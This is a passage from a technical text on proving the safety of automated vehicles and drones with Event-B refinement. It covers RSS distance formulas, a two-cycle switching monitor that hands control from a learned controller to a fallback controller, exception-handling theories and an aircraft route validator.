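$$d_{\min}=\max\!\Big(0,\; v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\Big).$$

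The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops. For two cars at 10 metres per second, with $\rho=1$ second, $a=b=2$ and $b_{\max}=8$ metres per second squared, the gap is $10+1+36-6.25=40.75$ metres.

An RSS rule pairs such a condition with a "proper response", which is what the car must do when the condition is about to fail. During the response time, the car may drive as before if it accelerates at no more than $a$. It must then brake at $b$ or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over successive dangerous episodes that a car following this rule never hits the car in front.

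The proof applies only if the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$. A very high $b_{\max}$ is less likely to be exceeded, but in the limit the rear car must treat every car in front as stationary, which would prevent normal traffic flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set $b_{\max}$ and the other constants. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic scenes for testing, calls RSS widely adopted and its distance formulas intentionally conservative.

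If a car that has to pull over only keeps its distance from the car ahead, it may avoid a collision but stay trapped in the wrong lane. Goal-aware RSS, the extension that Kobayashi and colleagues use, splits the journey into subscenarios: prepare to merge, change to the middle lane, change to the shoulder, and stop at the mark. Working backwards, its users first calculate what must be true for the stop to succeed, then make this part of the goal of the last lane change, and continue in the same way to the first subscenario. The earlier manoeuvres must therefore also satisfy the inequality for the stop.

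### A model of the whole controller

The most abstract machine has two variables, the car's position $x$ and speed $v$. Let $T$ be the position of the mark, $b$ the car's comfortable braking rate, and write $\phi$ for the stopping condition:

$$\phi(x,v):\quad T-x \;\ge\; \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The invariants are $0\le x\le T$, $0\le v\le v_{\max}$ and $\phi(x,v)$. The only event after initialisation is *run*, which covers one control cycle. It has two parameters, the position $p_x$ and speed $p_v$ at the end of the cycle, and sets $x'=p_x$ and $v'=p_v$. Part of its guard is physical. With the cycle as the unit of time and $a$ as the maximum acceleration,

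$$x\le p_x\le x+v+\tfrac12a, \qquad v-b_{\max}\le p_v\le v+a.$$

The rest of the guard requires $p_x$ and $p_v$ to satisfy the invariants, including $\phi(p_x,p_v)$.

Invariant preservation is therefore trivial, because the guard already contains what the developer has to prove. The harder proofs come in the later models, where every event that refines *run* needs a guard that implies the guard of *run*. Whoever adds a learned controller has to show that its cycles also end with enough road to stop.

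### Adding the switch

In the next machine, the variable *ctrl* records whether the learned controller or the fallback controller is driving, and another variable records the car's speed when the fallback controller last took over. The machine splits *run* into events according to which controller drives during the cycle and which will drive in the next one. In one of these events, the learned controller drives until the end of the cycle, and then the fallback controller takes over.

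Nobody can prove that a learned controller will choose a $p_x$ and $p_v$ that satisfy $\phi$. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore remove this part of the guard from the event that hands control to the fallback controller, and guard strengthening obliges them to prove it from something else. They add an invariant. Whenever the learned controller is driving, $\phi$ must still hold after one cycle at full acceleration:

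$$\mathit{ctrl}=\text{learned} \;\Rightarrow\; \phi\big(x+v+\tfrac12a,\; v+a\big).$$

The condition $\phi$ is harder to satisfy when the car is further along the road or moving faster, so full acceleration is the worst the learned controller can do. The missing guard therefore checks that enough road would remain after one cycle of full acceleration. If so, enough would remain after anything else the controller does in that cycle.

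Every event must also preserve the new invariant, and the switching condition comes from this requirement. Suppose the learned controller drives for a cycle and keeps control. The car is now at $p_x$ with speed $p_v$, and the invariant requires $\phi$ to hold after another cycle at full acceleration. The model does not yet guarantee this, because the old invariant covers only one cycle and the learned controller may have just driven that cycle at full acceleration.

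The unproved formula itself shows what to add. Starting from the largest possible $p_x$ and $p_v$, another cycle at full acceleration gives

$$p_x+p_v+\tfrac12a\le x+2v+2a, \qquad p_v+a\le v+2a.$$

So the proof succeeds if the learned controller may keep control only when

$$\phi(x+2v+2a,\; v+2a)$$

is true at the start of the cycle. This is the look-ahead of two cycles. Kobayashi and colleagues report that they derived the switching condition by attempting the proof.

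To see more clearly why the second cycle is needed, suppose the car is 60 metres from the mark and moving at 10 metres per second, with $a=b=2$ metres per second squared and one-second cycles.

| Moment | Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | Road needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60 | 10 | 25 |
| After one cycle at full acceleration | 49 | 12 | 36 |
| After two cycles at full acceleration | 36 | 14 | 49 |

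A switch that checked only one cycle ahead would calculate 49 metres left and 36 needed for comfortable braking, and would leave the learned controller in charge. If that controller accelerated fully, the car would begin the next cycle with 49 metres left at 12 metres per second. The switch would then detect the danger, but a handover takes effect only at the end of a cycle. By then the car could have 36 metres left and need 49, so comfortable braking would carry it 13 metres past the mark. With the two-cycle test, the switch detects the shortfall at 60 metres, so the learned controller finishes the current cycle, which is safe, and the fallback controller then takes over.

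The RSS formula gives the same figures if the mark is treated as a stationary car ($v_f=0$). The distance is 47 metres with a response time of one cycle and 73 metres with two. The switch therefore tests against an RSS distance whose response time covers the current cycle and the next.

The test is also cautious. At 10 metres per second, comfortable braking takes 25 metres, but the monitor takes control from the learned controller once fewer than 73 remain. Most of the difference comes from the long cycles in the example. If the cycles lasted a tenth of a second, the response time would be 0.2 seconds and the threshold about 29 metres. A designer can therefore let the learned controller keep control for much longer by making the switch faster, without changing the rest of the proof.

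### Adding the fallback manoeuvre

In the switching model the fallback controller still has no definite plan. The model limits its effects, for instance by forbidding it to go faster than when it took over, but leaves its commands open. The last machine supplies them. The fallback controller holds its speed for a time and then brakes at $b$ until the car stops. When it takes over at $(x,v)$, it calculates

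$$t_{\text{cruise}}=\frac{T-x}{v}-\frac{v}{2b}, \qquad t_{\text{brake}}=\frac{v}{b}.$$

If the learned controller accelerated fully in its last cycle, the fallback controller starts 49 metres from the mark at 12 metres per second. It cruises for $49/12-12/4\approx1.08$ seconds, covering 13 metres, then brakes for 6 seconds over the other 36 and stops the car exactly at the mark. If the learned controller held its speed instead, 50 metres remain at 10 metres per second, and the fallback controller cruises for 2.5 seconds and brakes for 5.

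New invariants relate these two times to the car's motion. While the fallback controller is driving, the speed must equal $b\,t_{\text{brake}}$, and the distance left must equal the distance the rest of the manoeuvre will cover. In the 49-metre case, the speed is $2\times6=12$ and the distance left is $13+36=49$.

Guard strengthening can now be proved for specific commands. In a cycle where the fallback controller only cruises, the event's abstract guards about the speed limit, the mark and the braking distance are replaced by the equations $p_x=x+v$ and $p_v=v$ and the condition that at least one full cycle of cruising remains. The speed limit still holds because the speed has not changed. The distance left before the cycle was $v\,t_{\text{cruise}}+v^2/(2b)$, and the cycle uses up $v$. Since $t_{\text{cruise}}\ge1$, at least $v^2/(2b)$ remains, which is $\phi$.

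The switch can return control to the learned controller if the two-cycle test succeeds while the fallback controller is driving. How long the fallback drives depends partly on how the learned controller drove before the switch. Starting from 49 metres at 12 metres per second, the test never succeeds, because it would need 92 metres and cruising only brings the car closer to the mark. If the learned controller had braked to 6 metres per second in its last cycle, about 52 metres would remain and the test would need 41, so the learned controller could regain control after one cycle.

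### Assumptions behind the proof

The learned controller's events keep the guards of *run* that forbid the car from reversing, exceeding its maximum acceleration, or breaking the speed limit $v_{\max}$. Event-B does not distinguish a guard that software checks from one that the modeller assumes. The switch's two-cycle guard becomes a test in the code, whereas the learned controller's speed-limit guard only removes speeding from the model, and a real network could still command it.

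The consequences differ from guard to guard. The maximum acceleration, unlike the speed limit, is a physical property of the car, and engineers can measure it, preferably downhill, where the car accelerates fastest. If the learned controller broke the speed limit while staying within that acceleration, the car would still stop in time, because the switch uses the car's actual speed. But the model's guarantee about the limit would be false. A device that caps the speed command would enforce the assumption, and the developer would then have to model that device as well. For each guard that remains on a learned controller's event, a reviewer should be able to name the physical fact or the software that makes it true.

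Another gap is that the stopping model calculates where the car can be at the end of each cycle and checks the invariants only at that point. This is enough for the mark, because a car that never reverses and has not passed the mark by the end of a cycle cannot have passed it earlier. It is not enough for the speed limit, because the car could exceed the limit and slow down again within one cycle. Similarly, the distance to a moving car could be safe at both ends of a cycle and too short in between. Banach (2024), in *Autonomous System Safety Properties with Multi-Machine Hybrid Event-B*, considers plain Event-B poorly suited to systems that combine software with continuous motion, because its events are separate jumps. His alternative, Hybrid Event-B, adds events that last for a period and follow differential equations.

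The model also leaves out errors in sensing the mark's position. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest a safety margin, and a later section covers the problem.

The proofs can also take a lot of manual work. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) reports that Rodin, the usual software for Event-B, proves most obligations automatically. Kobayashi and colleagues had to prove all of theirs by hand, because positions and speeds are real numbers, which require an extension of Event-B that Rodin's automatic provers handle badly. They expected links to outside solvers to help. Language models may also do some of the modelling. *Event-B Agent* (2026) has one divide written requirements among refinement steps and propose gluing invariants, and uses the proof obligations to check each step. In its small example, a program that searches for a minimum, one requirement goes into the first step and the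 other five into the second.

The subscenarios with other traffic rely on a much stronger assumption, that every other car keeps a constant speed. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023), which uses a program logic instead of Event-B, adds a second fallback controller for when this assumption fails. As long as the other cars keep their speeds, the first fallback controller takes the car to its stopping place. If one of them changes speed, the second takes over and brakes according to the original RSS rule, which avoids a collision but may not bring the car to its stopping place.

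Each case has its own proven guarantee. With constant speeds, the car keeps its safe distances and reaches its goal. With changing speeds, it still avoids hitting anyone in front, but it is not guaranteed to reach the goal. The second guarantee also requires cars behind to keep their own safe distance, since braking can't prevent a collision from the rear.

If controllers can hand control back, the system might also switch between them forever and never finish. Eberhart and colleagues offer two remedies, a limit on the number of switches and a timer.

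In the simulations, a research planner from Mazda served as the unproved controller. It chose among many sampled paths and was not a neural network, though the proof treats either as a black box. There were no collisions, and the car reached its stopping place in every run where the other cars did not brake. In two runs, a car in the next lane braked while the controlled car was accelerating to merge. The collision-avoiding controller braked and later returned control. The car merged where it had planned to after a short disturbance and behind a different car after a longer one, and it reached the shoulder both times. The simulations agree with the proofs, but they used the same scenario and do not test how often real traffic breaks the remaining assumptions.

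### From stopping to changing lanes

Kobayashi and colleagues then modelled the subscenario that precedes the stop, in which the car moves onto the shoulder from the lane beside it while another car drives ahead. They could not reuse any of the stopping machines directly, because the variables and the safety condition are different, but they followed the same plan of modelling the whole controller, then the switch, then the manoeuvre.

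The safety condition now requires enough road to stop at the mark and a gap to the car ahead of at least the RSS distance. (*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) notes that in RSS two vehicles are in danger only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, so a lane change can create a danger.) This model leaves response time out of the RSS distance because the two-cycle look-ahead already allows for the delay. The switching condition keeps its form, except that it also projects the position of the car ahead two cycles forward at that car's constant speed.

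To avoid a second coordinate for the sideways movement, Kobayashi and colleagues give the lane change a fixed duration and add a variable for the time elapsed. The fallback controller again cruises and then brakes, but it does not have to stop by the end. Suppose it takes over with four seconds of the lane change remaining, when the car is 49 metres from the mark and travelling at 12 metres per second. It cruises for 1.08 seconds as before and brakes for the other 2.92. The car enters the shoulder at about 6.2 metres per second with 9.5 metres to go, which is exactly its braking distance. Calculating the conditions backwards ensures that the stopping manoeuvre can then begin by braking.

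The new proof about the gap depends on the constant-speed assumption. The subscenario requires the car to be no faster than the one ahead, and the fallback controller never accelerates, so the gap cannot shrink while the fallback controller is driving, provided the car ahead never slows down. If that car brakes, the argument fails, even though the RSS distance allows for emergency braking.

The remaining subscenarios needed more adaptation. Changing to the middle lane adds another car whose distance matters. Preparing to merge has four possible proper responses, such as accelerating to pass one car or slowing down to match the speed of another. Kobayashi and colleagues represented all four as periods of acceleration, cruising and braking, each of variable length, and added a variable to record which response the fallback controller had chosen.

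The method arguably divided the difficulty among several proofs without removing it. The modellers could prove properties of the switch without mentioning cruising times, and properties of cruising without considering what a learned controller might do. But each subscenario still needed its own conditions, which they had to prove. The evidence that this division makes the work easier is their own experience, since they did not compare it with a model built in one step.

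### What refinement preserves and what it can lose

Each step of a refined machine matches a step of the abstract one or leaves the abstract variables unchanged. An invariant proved for the abstract machine therefore holds in every state that the refined machine reaches. For the car, $\phi$ and the ban on passing the mark hold in the final model, even though the developer stated them before adding the cruising times and the switch.

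The obligations described so far do not guarantee progress. They apply only to steps that occur, so a refined machine whose guards are all false would pass. Hoang describes two extra obligations that help. *Relative deadlock-freeness* requires that some refined event can occur whenever some abstract event could. *Convergence* requires a number that every new event reduces and that cannot fall below zero, so that new events cannot go on forever and prevent the old ones from occurring.

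Even these do not always preserve what a developer cares about. *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B* (Stock, Leuschel and Mashkoor, 2025) gives an example with a counter that starts at 0. Event *a* changes it to either 1 or 2, and event *b* can occur only when it is 2. In the refinement, *a* always changes the counter to 1. Refinement permits this because it settles a choice the abstract machine left open, but *b* can now never happen. Relative deadlock-freeness still holds, because it applies only to states in which the abstract machine could continue. The abstract machine is also stuck at 1, and the refined machine never reaches 2.

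Stock and colleagues propose a stricter form of refinement that also compares which events a machine refuses after each run, and they built a tool to check it. When they applied the tool to an existing model of railway signalling, they found a new event that could repeat for ever without changing anything, and combinations of routes that the abstract model allowed but the refinement did not. They corrected both problems. The check needs a finite number of states, so it cannot be applied as it stands to a car whose position is a real number. It is also most useful when the refinement only changes how the data are represented and should preserve all behaviour, whereas adding a switch should remove some.

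The stopping example lacks a progress requirement from the beginning. Suppose the learned controller parks the car 60 metres short of the mark and leaves it there. After two cycles at full acceleration from rest, the car would have 56 metres left and need 4 to stop, so the switch does not intervene. All the invariants hold for as long as the car sits there. Handing over to the fallback controller after a time limit would not help, because that controller can only hold the car's current speed, which is zero, and then brake. Anyone who needs the car to arrive has to add that requirement and a fallback controller that can accelerate.

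Refinement can also weaken a requirement to pursue a goal, because removing an agent's options can put the goal out of reach. Li and Smith, in *A Refinement Framework for Autonomous Agents*, describe a driver agent that receives travel times from a navigation device and whose goal is that its journey time should never go up. The agent must choose actions that can achieve the goal whenever it is within reach, but may do anything when it is not. If the time on the current route rises from 40 minutes to 45 and a 35-minute alternative appears, an agent that can change routes must take the alternative. For an ordinary machine, removing the ability to change routes is a valid refinement, because it only takes options away. But it also puts the goal out of reach, so the refined agent may stay on the 45-minute route, which the original was not allowed to do. Li and Smith add a further proof obligation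 to deal with such cases.

A valid refinement can also reveal information that the abstract model kept secret. Suppose an abstract model lets a parked car transmit either of two status codes. A refinement sends one code if there is a passenger on board and the other if the car is empty. The refinement is valid because the abstract model allowed both codes, but anyone who receives the code can now tell whether the car is occupied. Detecting this leak requires comparing a run with a passenger to a run without one, whereas an invariant applies to one state at a time. A developer who needs the code to reveal nothing has to state this as a requirement on pairs of runs and prove it again for each refinement that settles an open choice.

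## Leaving failures out at first and adding them later

In the first model of the stopping car, the brakes always work and the car always has the mark's location. Designers often start with a model like this, which specifies what a system does when everything works. They prove what they can about it, then add failures and the responses to them in later refinement steps. This is called deferred exception handling, where an exception is a failure or rare case that interrupts the normal course of a program.

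In *Exceptions for Dependability*, Sekerinski explains the appeal of leaving failures out at first with a program of four statements, two of which can fail. If the programmer tests whether each of those two succeeded, the tests and alternative branches nest, and a reader can no longer see the original four steps. Many programming languages therefore have a try-catch statement. The programmer writes the four steps together in a "try" block and puts the response to failure in a separate handler, which runs as soon as any step fails. Jones, Hayes and Jackson discuss a similar separation for control programs, between normal operation and the detection and management of faults.

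### Why an ideal specification is hard to refine

*On a New Notion of Partial Refinement* (Sekerinski and Zhang, 2013) specifies a collection of integers with an operation that returns their sum. Suppose the computer can store integers from −128 to 127 and the collection holds 100, 60 and −90. The sum is 70, which fits, but a program that adds the numbers in this order reaches 160 after the second one and overflows.

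The specification requires a sum, but the program sometimes fails to return one, so the program does not refine the specification. The designer could add every memory and arithmetic limit to the specification, but it would then lose the brevity that made it useful. Sekerinski and Zhang point out that no realistic program can implement their short version faithfully.

In Event-B, the basic proof obligations apply only to steps that occur. A failure that only prevents something, such as a message that never arrives, therefore satisfies them, but a failure that changes an abstract variable may not. For example, if the car in the abstract model never covers more than 15 metres in a cycle but the car in the detailed model skids 20 metres on ice, no abstract step matches the skid and the proof fails.

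### A failure event with its causes left open

One fix is to include failure in an early model without giving its causes. The sign recogniser's "error" event was introduced this way, and later refinements tied it to particular metamorphic relations. Lopatkin's *A Method for Rigorous Development of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (2013) builds a method for Event-B around this idea and applies it to an airlock, a two-door chamber between a low-pressure area and a high-pressure one.

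In the airlock's first model, nothing breaks. Its invariants require that a door is open only when the pressure on both sides is equal, and that at least one door is always closed. The second model adds a variable, *stopped*, that is initially false. Each of the twelve existing events gains a guard requiring *stopped* to be false. A new event, *stop*, can set *stopped* to true at any time, for no stated reason.

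Later models add the specific failures that explain why the airlock stops. Each door has two simple sensors, for "fully open" and "fully closed", and a position sensor that can stand in for them. If one of these sensors fails, the system does not open that door. If a part without a spare, such as the pump, fails, the whole airlock stops. An event such as "the pump fails and the airlock stops" is a valid refinement of *stop* because it only restricts when *stop* may occur.

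Lopatkin arranges the work in this order:

1. Model the behaviour without failures.
2. Add the abstract stop, unless the system can hide every failure from its users.
3. Refine the normal behaviour until the model contains the components that the fault-tolerance requirements mention.
4. Give each component its error states, which replace part of the general stop.
5. Restrict the system's behaviour so that it reacts to each error as required, and repeat from step 3 for smaller components.
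6. For a control system, add the sensors and actuators, and finally the control cycle.

The method leaves the details of failures for later, but the designer has to consider failures from the beginning. Lopatkin recommends a hazard and failure analysis before any modelling starts, because the designer needs to know roughly what can fail at the most detailed level to choose the right abstraction for the first, most abstract model.

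Another of Lopatkin's rules is that the guards of environment events should not mention the controller's variables unless the designer states the reason as an assumption. If the event "the pressure sensor fails" had the guard "both doors are closed", the model would leave out sensor failures that happen while a door is open. The airlock model does include one explicit simplifying assumption, that the system always finishes reacting to one failure before the next occurs.

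The abstract *stop* is easy to add, but it weakens the airlock model and has no equivalent for a moving car. No invariant limits how soon the airlock stops, and once it has stopped, an event that changes nothing repeats for ever, which would violate the convergence obligation. Stopping may also be less safe than it appears from the invariants, because the rules about doors and pressure still hold if the airlock stops with someone locked inside. Lopatkin therefore adds a sensor that detects a person in the chamber, and in one of the failure cases the system must let that person out through the inner door before it stops.

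### Partial refinement

Sekerinski and Zhang keep the ideal specification unchanged and relax the refinement relation. They treat a program as having a normal exit and an exceptional exit. Let $wp(S,Q,R)$ be the weakest starting condition under which $S$ is certain to finish, with $Q$ true if it exits normally and $R$ true if it exits exceptionally. Nishimura (2009), in *Refining Exceptions in Four-Valued Logic*, explains that the older theory, which uses only one final condition, does not distinguish a failure from a program that never finishes. A handler that caught failures would therefore also have to catch endless loops.

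The statement *raise* changes nothing and takes the exceptional exit. Write $S \sqcap \mathit{raise}$ for a program that may either run $S$ or fail immediately. Then $T$ is a partial refinement of $S$ when

$$S \sqcap \mathit{raise} \sqsubseteq T, \quad\text{that is,}\quad wp(S,Q,R)\wedge R \Rightarrow wp(T,Q,R) \text{ for every } Q \text{ and } R.$$

If $T$ finishes normally, it must produce a result that $S$ allows. It may also fail where $S$ would have succeeded, provided it leaves the state as it was at the start. The overflowing sum meets this condition, because the program discards its running total and the collection still holds 100, 60 and −90. The program may alter its own internal data before it fails, as long as the specification's variables keep their values.

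Under this definition, *raise* is a partial refinement of every specification, so even a program that always fails is acceptable. Sekerinski and Zhang use this to represent features nobody has written yet. Two partial implementations that cover different cases can later be combined into one that covers both.

A program built from partial refinements is not always a partial refinement itself. Suppose a bank transfer first takes £50 from Ann's account and then adds £50 to Ben's. The second step may fail, but if it does, it changes nothing, so it is a partial refinement of an ideal step that always adds the £50. The whole transfer is not a partial refinement of an ideal transfer, because a failure in the second step leaves Ann £50 poorer. The programmer has to add code that returns her money when this happens.

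Sekerinski and Zhang list three reasons why a program may fall short of its specification: built-in limits such as memory, features left for later, and genuine faults in software or hardware. Their worked examples cover the first two, and they write that the third needs further work. Monitors exist mainly because of genuine faults, so the theory is least developed for the case that matters most to their designers.

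### When nobody can restore the state

Tian Zhang (2013) develops the idea further in his doctoral thesis, *A Unifying Theory of Multi-Exit Programs*. He renames partial refinement "fail-safe refinement" and keeps the requirement to preserve the initial state. He illustrates the related idea of failing safely with a database transaction, which either succeeds or restores the original records. A database can do this because its state consists of stored values, which it can copy.

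A car cannot return to the state it was in before a failure. Suppose it is 60 metres from the mark, travelling at 10 metres per second, and the learned controller crashes half a second into the cycle. The car is now 55 metres from the mark, and no handler can put it back at 60. Fail-safe refinement would rule out this failure however well the handler dealt with it.

Another definition in the thesis, fail-safe correctness, is more useful here. It involves three conditions:

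$$\langle p\rangle\, S\, \langle q, r\rangle \quad\text{when}\quad p \Rightarrow wp(S,\, q,\, p \vee r).$$

If $S$ starts with $p$ true, it ends with $q$ true on success, and with $p$ or $r$ true on failure. Many states may satisfy $p$, so a failing program can change the state and still leave $p$ true. Fail-safe refinement is stricter because it has to preserve statements of this form for every $p$, including a $p$ that only the starting state satisfies.

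For the car, the designer can choose the stopping condition $\phi$ as $p$. If the learned controller accelerates fully for one cycle and then crashes, the car is moving at 12 metres per second with 49 metres left. It needs 36 metres to stop, so $\phi$ is still true even though the car's position and speed have changed. The condition $r$ can describe another acceptable outcome, such as standing still on the shoulder. Zhang mentions a similar practice in object-oriented programming, where an operation that fails must at least leave its object's invariant true so that the rest of the program can keep using the object.

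The handler takes time too, and the car keeps moving while it runs. If starting the fallback controller takes half a second at 12 metres per second, the car covers another 6 metres, and the remaining 43 are enough. If it takes two seconds, only 25 metres remain and the car will overrun the mark. The designer therefore has to prove the condition for the moment when the fallback controller begins to act, which may be well after the failure.

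### Retrenchment and layered assumptions

Sometimes a real system departs from its ideal model in a way that leaves a different result instead of an unchanged state. Richard Banach and Michael Poppleton developed retrenchment for such cases. As Sekerinski and Zhang describe it, the developer adds two relations to each operation. The "within" relation limits the situations in which the detailed operation has to match the abstract one, and the "concedes" relation permits additional results. In the notation of the simulation obligation, with $v$ for the abstract variables, $w$ for the detailed ones and $J$ for the gluing invariant, a simplified form is

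$$J(v,w)\wedge \mathit{within}\wedge R(p,w,w') \;\Rightarrow\; \exists v':\; Q(p,v,v')\wedge\big(J(v',w')\vee \mathit{concedes}\big).$$

Suppose an abstract cruise controller sets the car's speed to whatever the driver requests, but the real engine cannot exceed 50 metres per second. $J$ is the condition that the abstract and real speeds are equal. The "within" relation might restrict the claim to level roads, and the "concedes" relation covers the case where the request is above 50 and the real speed is exactly 50. Both models reach 40 when the driver requests 40, but when the driver requests 60, the abstract car travels at 60 and the real one at 50, which the "concedes" relation permits.

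The next step then starts with $J$ false, so the formula guarantees nothing about that step. Refinement carries invariants of the abstract model over automatically, but retrenchment does not. Retrenchment also provides no signal while the system runs, and a switch needs one to act on. Under partial refinement, the caller receives an exception and can respond. A concession instead records the difference for the system's developers, which is an honest way to document a limit of the engine.

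A designer can instead state several guarantees from the beginning, each with its own assumption. Write $A/G$ for "if $A$ holds, the system guarantees $G$". A normal layer $A_1/G_1$ might have a layer $A_2/G_2$ beneath it, with a weaker assumption and a weaker guarantee:

$$A_1\Rightarrow A_2, \qquad G_1\Rightarrow G_2.$$

The two fallback controllers of Eberhart and colleagues fit this scheme, because only the first controller's guarantee assumes that the other cars keep their speeds. Jones and colleagues derive the specification of a control program from explicit assumptions about the physical world. In *Deriving specifications of control programs for cyber physical systems*, Burns, Hayes and Jones nest these assumptions and attach timing requirements at several scales. They then challenge each assumption in turn to see where the system needs to be more robust.

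Iliasov, Dotti and Romanovsky, in *Structuring Specifications with Modes*, give refinement rules for a similar scheme in which a system has several modes of operation. A developer who refines a mode may weaken its assumption and strengthen its guarantee, but not the reverse. This is the original obstacle in another form, because a designer who discovers late that a guarantee depends on every message arriving cannot simply add that condition to the assumption.

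The example is a car's cruise control. The outermost guarantee is that the car stays below a speed limit and changes speed only gradually. A later model adds faults in other parts of the car, such as a low battery. When one occurs, the driver takes over and the system tries to recover. It then either makes cruise control available again or withdraws it until the driver restarts the car. The outermost guarantee still holds because it does not require cruise control to be available. But it depends on an idealised car that always obeys commands, so a brake fault would invalidate it.

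### Handlers for a controller that cannot pause

Sekerinski proves several standard patterns for handling exceptions. The notation $\{P\}\,S\,\{Q,R\}$ means that $S$, started with $P$ true, finishes with $Q$ true on the normal exit or $R$ true on the exceptional one. A single postcondition, as in $\{H\}\,T\,\{Q\}$, means that $T$ always finishes normally.

| Pattern | What happens after a failure | Conditions to prove | Use in a moving car |
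|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | A handler $T$ reaches the normal result anyway | $\{P\}S\{Q,H\}$ and $\{H\}T\{Q\}$ | Suitable if $T$ is fast enough |
| Rollback | The program restores a copy made earlier | $S$ keeps the copy intact if it fails, and the copy is enough to make $P$ true again | Only for the software's own data |
| Degraded service | A less desirable alternative $S_2$ tries to reach the same result | $\{P\}S_1\{Q,H\}$ and $\{H\}S_2\{Q,R\}$ | Suitable if $S_2$ can start from wherever $S_1$ left the car |
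| Repeated attempts | A repair $T$ makes $P$ true again, and $S$ runs again, up to $n$ times | $\{P\}S\{Q,R\}$ and $\{R\}T\{P\}$ | Only while there is still room to stop |

Sekerinski illustrates degraded service with the calculation of $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$. The program tries this formula first because it nearly always works. With $x=3\times10^{200}$ and $y=4\times10^{200}$, however, the squares are too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. The handler then divides both numbers by the larger one, calculates $\sqrt{0.75^2+1^2}=1.25$, and multiplies by $4\times10^{200}$ to get $5\times10^{200}$.

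A fallback controller also provides degraded service: it keeps the car able to stop but may give a slower or less comfortable ride. Its starting condition $H$ must include every state in which the learned controller might leave the car, so the switch looks two cycles ahead. Rollback can still be useful inside the software, for instance to discard a half-written plan, but the fallback controller has to work from the car's new position.

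A related pattern, the recovery block, checks the result of each alternative with an acceptance test. The test need not check all of the required result $Q$. If an alternative is known to achieve $Q_1$ and the test checks $A_1$, it is enough that $Q_1\wedge A_1\Rightarrow Q$. In Sha's sorting example, $Q_1$ is that the fast program has only rearranged the items, and $A_1$ is that the items are in order.

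The limit on repeated attempts has to depend on the car's motion. Suppose the car is 49 metres from the mark, travelling at 12 metres per second, and needs 36 metres to brake. It then has 13 metres to spare. If each request for a sensor reading takes a tenth of a second, the car travels 1.2 metres per attempt. Ten attempts use 12 metres, and an eleventh would bring the total to 13.2, which is too far. Sekerinski's conditional retry pattern could express this rule, because it allows another attempt only while a chosen condition holds and requires a quantity that falls with every attempt. His theory does not yet cover time-outs, so the designer of a real-time controller has to prove separately that each attempt ends on time.

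### A route validator for unmanned aircraft

*Formal Development of Policing Functions for Intelligent Systems* (Bogdiukiewicz, Butler and colleagues, 2017) applies stepwise refinement to a system that plans routes for several unmanned aircraft. The planner relies on heuristics and changes often, so the team left it unproved. They placed a route validator between the planner and the aircraft to check each new route before the ground station sends it.

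A route is a list of positions, each with a time. Two routes conflict if aircraft following them would ever come closer together than a minimum separation. A set of aircraft with their routes is consistent if no two of the routes conflict.

The first model has a variable *active*, which contains the route that each aircraft is flying. Its main invariant is that *active* is consistent. An event called *UpdateRoute* gives an aircraft a new route if *active* will remain consistent. The change takes effect immediately, as if the ground station and the aircraft shared one memory.

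In reality the ground station sends a command and waits for the aircraft to confirm it. Meanwhile it does not know whether the aircraft is flying the old route or the new one. The next model therefore adds a *cache*, which holds the last confirmed routes, and a set *pending* of commands without a confirmation. Two new invariants connect them with the first model:

$$\mathit{active}\subseteq \mathit{cache}\cup\mathit{pending}, \qquad \mathit{consistent}(\mathit{cache}\cup\mathit{pending}).$$

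The guard of *UpdateRoute* now requires only that the aircraft has a pending command for the new route. Guard strengthening requires a proof that *active* will be consistent after the change. Every route in the changed set still belongs to the cache or to *pending*, and removing routes from a consistent set cannot create a conflict, so the proof succeeds.

Because of the invariant, the ground station may have to change routes in stages. Suppose aircraft A is due over the east field at noon and aircraft B over the west field, and the operator wants to swap them. Both the present routes and the new ones are safe, but if A switches first and B is slow to respond, both will be over the west field at noon. The validator rejects the swap because the cache and the pending commands together would contain a conflict. The operator can instead send A to a third field, wait for confirmation, send B to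 the east field, wait again, and then send A to the west field.

A third model represents the messages as a set of commands on their way to aircraft and a set of confirmations on their way back. An invariant of the model is that any aircraft that has confirmed is already flying its new route. Messages can be delayed, but no event in the model loses one. Bogdiukiewicz and colleagues state that they leave out communication failures.

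### From the model to a C program

The main part of the validator is a function that finds all conflicts in a set of routes. Bogdiukiewicz and colleagues developed each C function separately. The abstract machine for a function has no variables and a single event. The function's inputs are constants, its precondition is a set of axioms, and the event's guard describes the correct output.

Refinement then introduces the loops. To find conflicts among $n$ routes, the outer loop takes each route in turn and the inner loop compares it with the routes after it. The outer loop's invariant is that after $i$ rounds, the list contains exactly the conflicts between each of the first $i$ routes and the routes after it. When the loop ends, the list is the output that the abstract event requires. The inner loop has its own abstract specification and its own chain of refinements, so neither proof covers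 both loops at once.

At the bottom is a comparison of two straight segments of flight. If the second aircraft is at $r$ relative to the first when the overlap in time begins, and its relative velocity is $u$, the distance between them is smallest at

$$t^* = -\frac{r\cdot u}{u\cdot u}.$$

Suppose one aircraft is 100 metres behind the other and 30 metres to the side, and is catching up at 10 metres per second. If the segments overlap for at least 10 seconds, the aircraft are closest after 10 seconds, at 30 metres. If the segments overlap for only 6 seconds, the aircraft are closest at the end of the overlap, at 50 metres. With a required separation of 40 metres, only the longer overlap is a conflict. The function treats these as separate cases, along with aircraft that are moving apart, aircraft with the same velocity, and segments that share a single moment or none.

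The proofs do not cover every detail of the C program. The models omit memory handling, represent the list of conflicts as a set, and use exact real numbers, which a computer can only approximate. Bogdiukiewicz and colleagues identify automatic code generation as a future need.

They tested the validator in simulated missions run by the aircraft company Tekever. Operators could plan routes that crossed in space but not in time, which are hard to check by eye. They also replaced the routes entered by hand with routes from scheduling algorithms, without having to change the validator.

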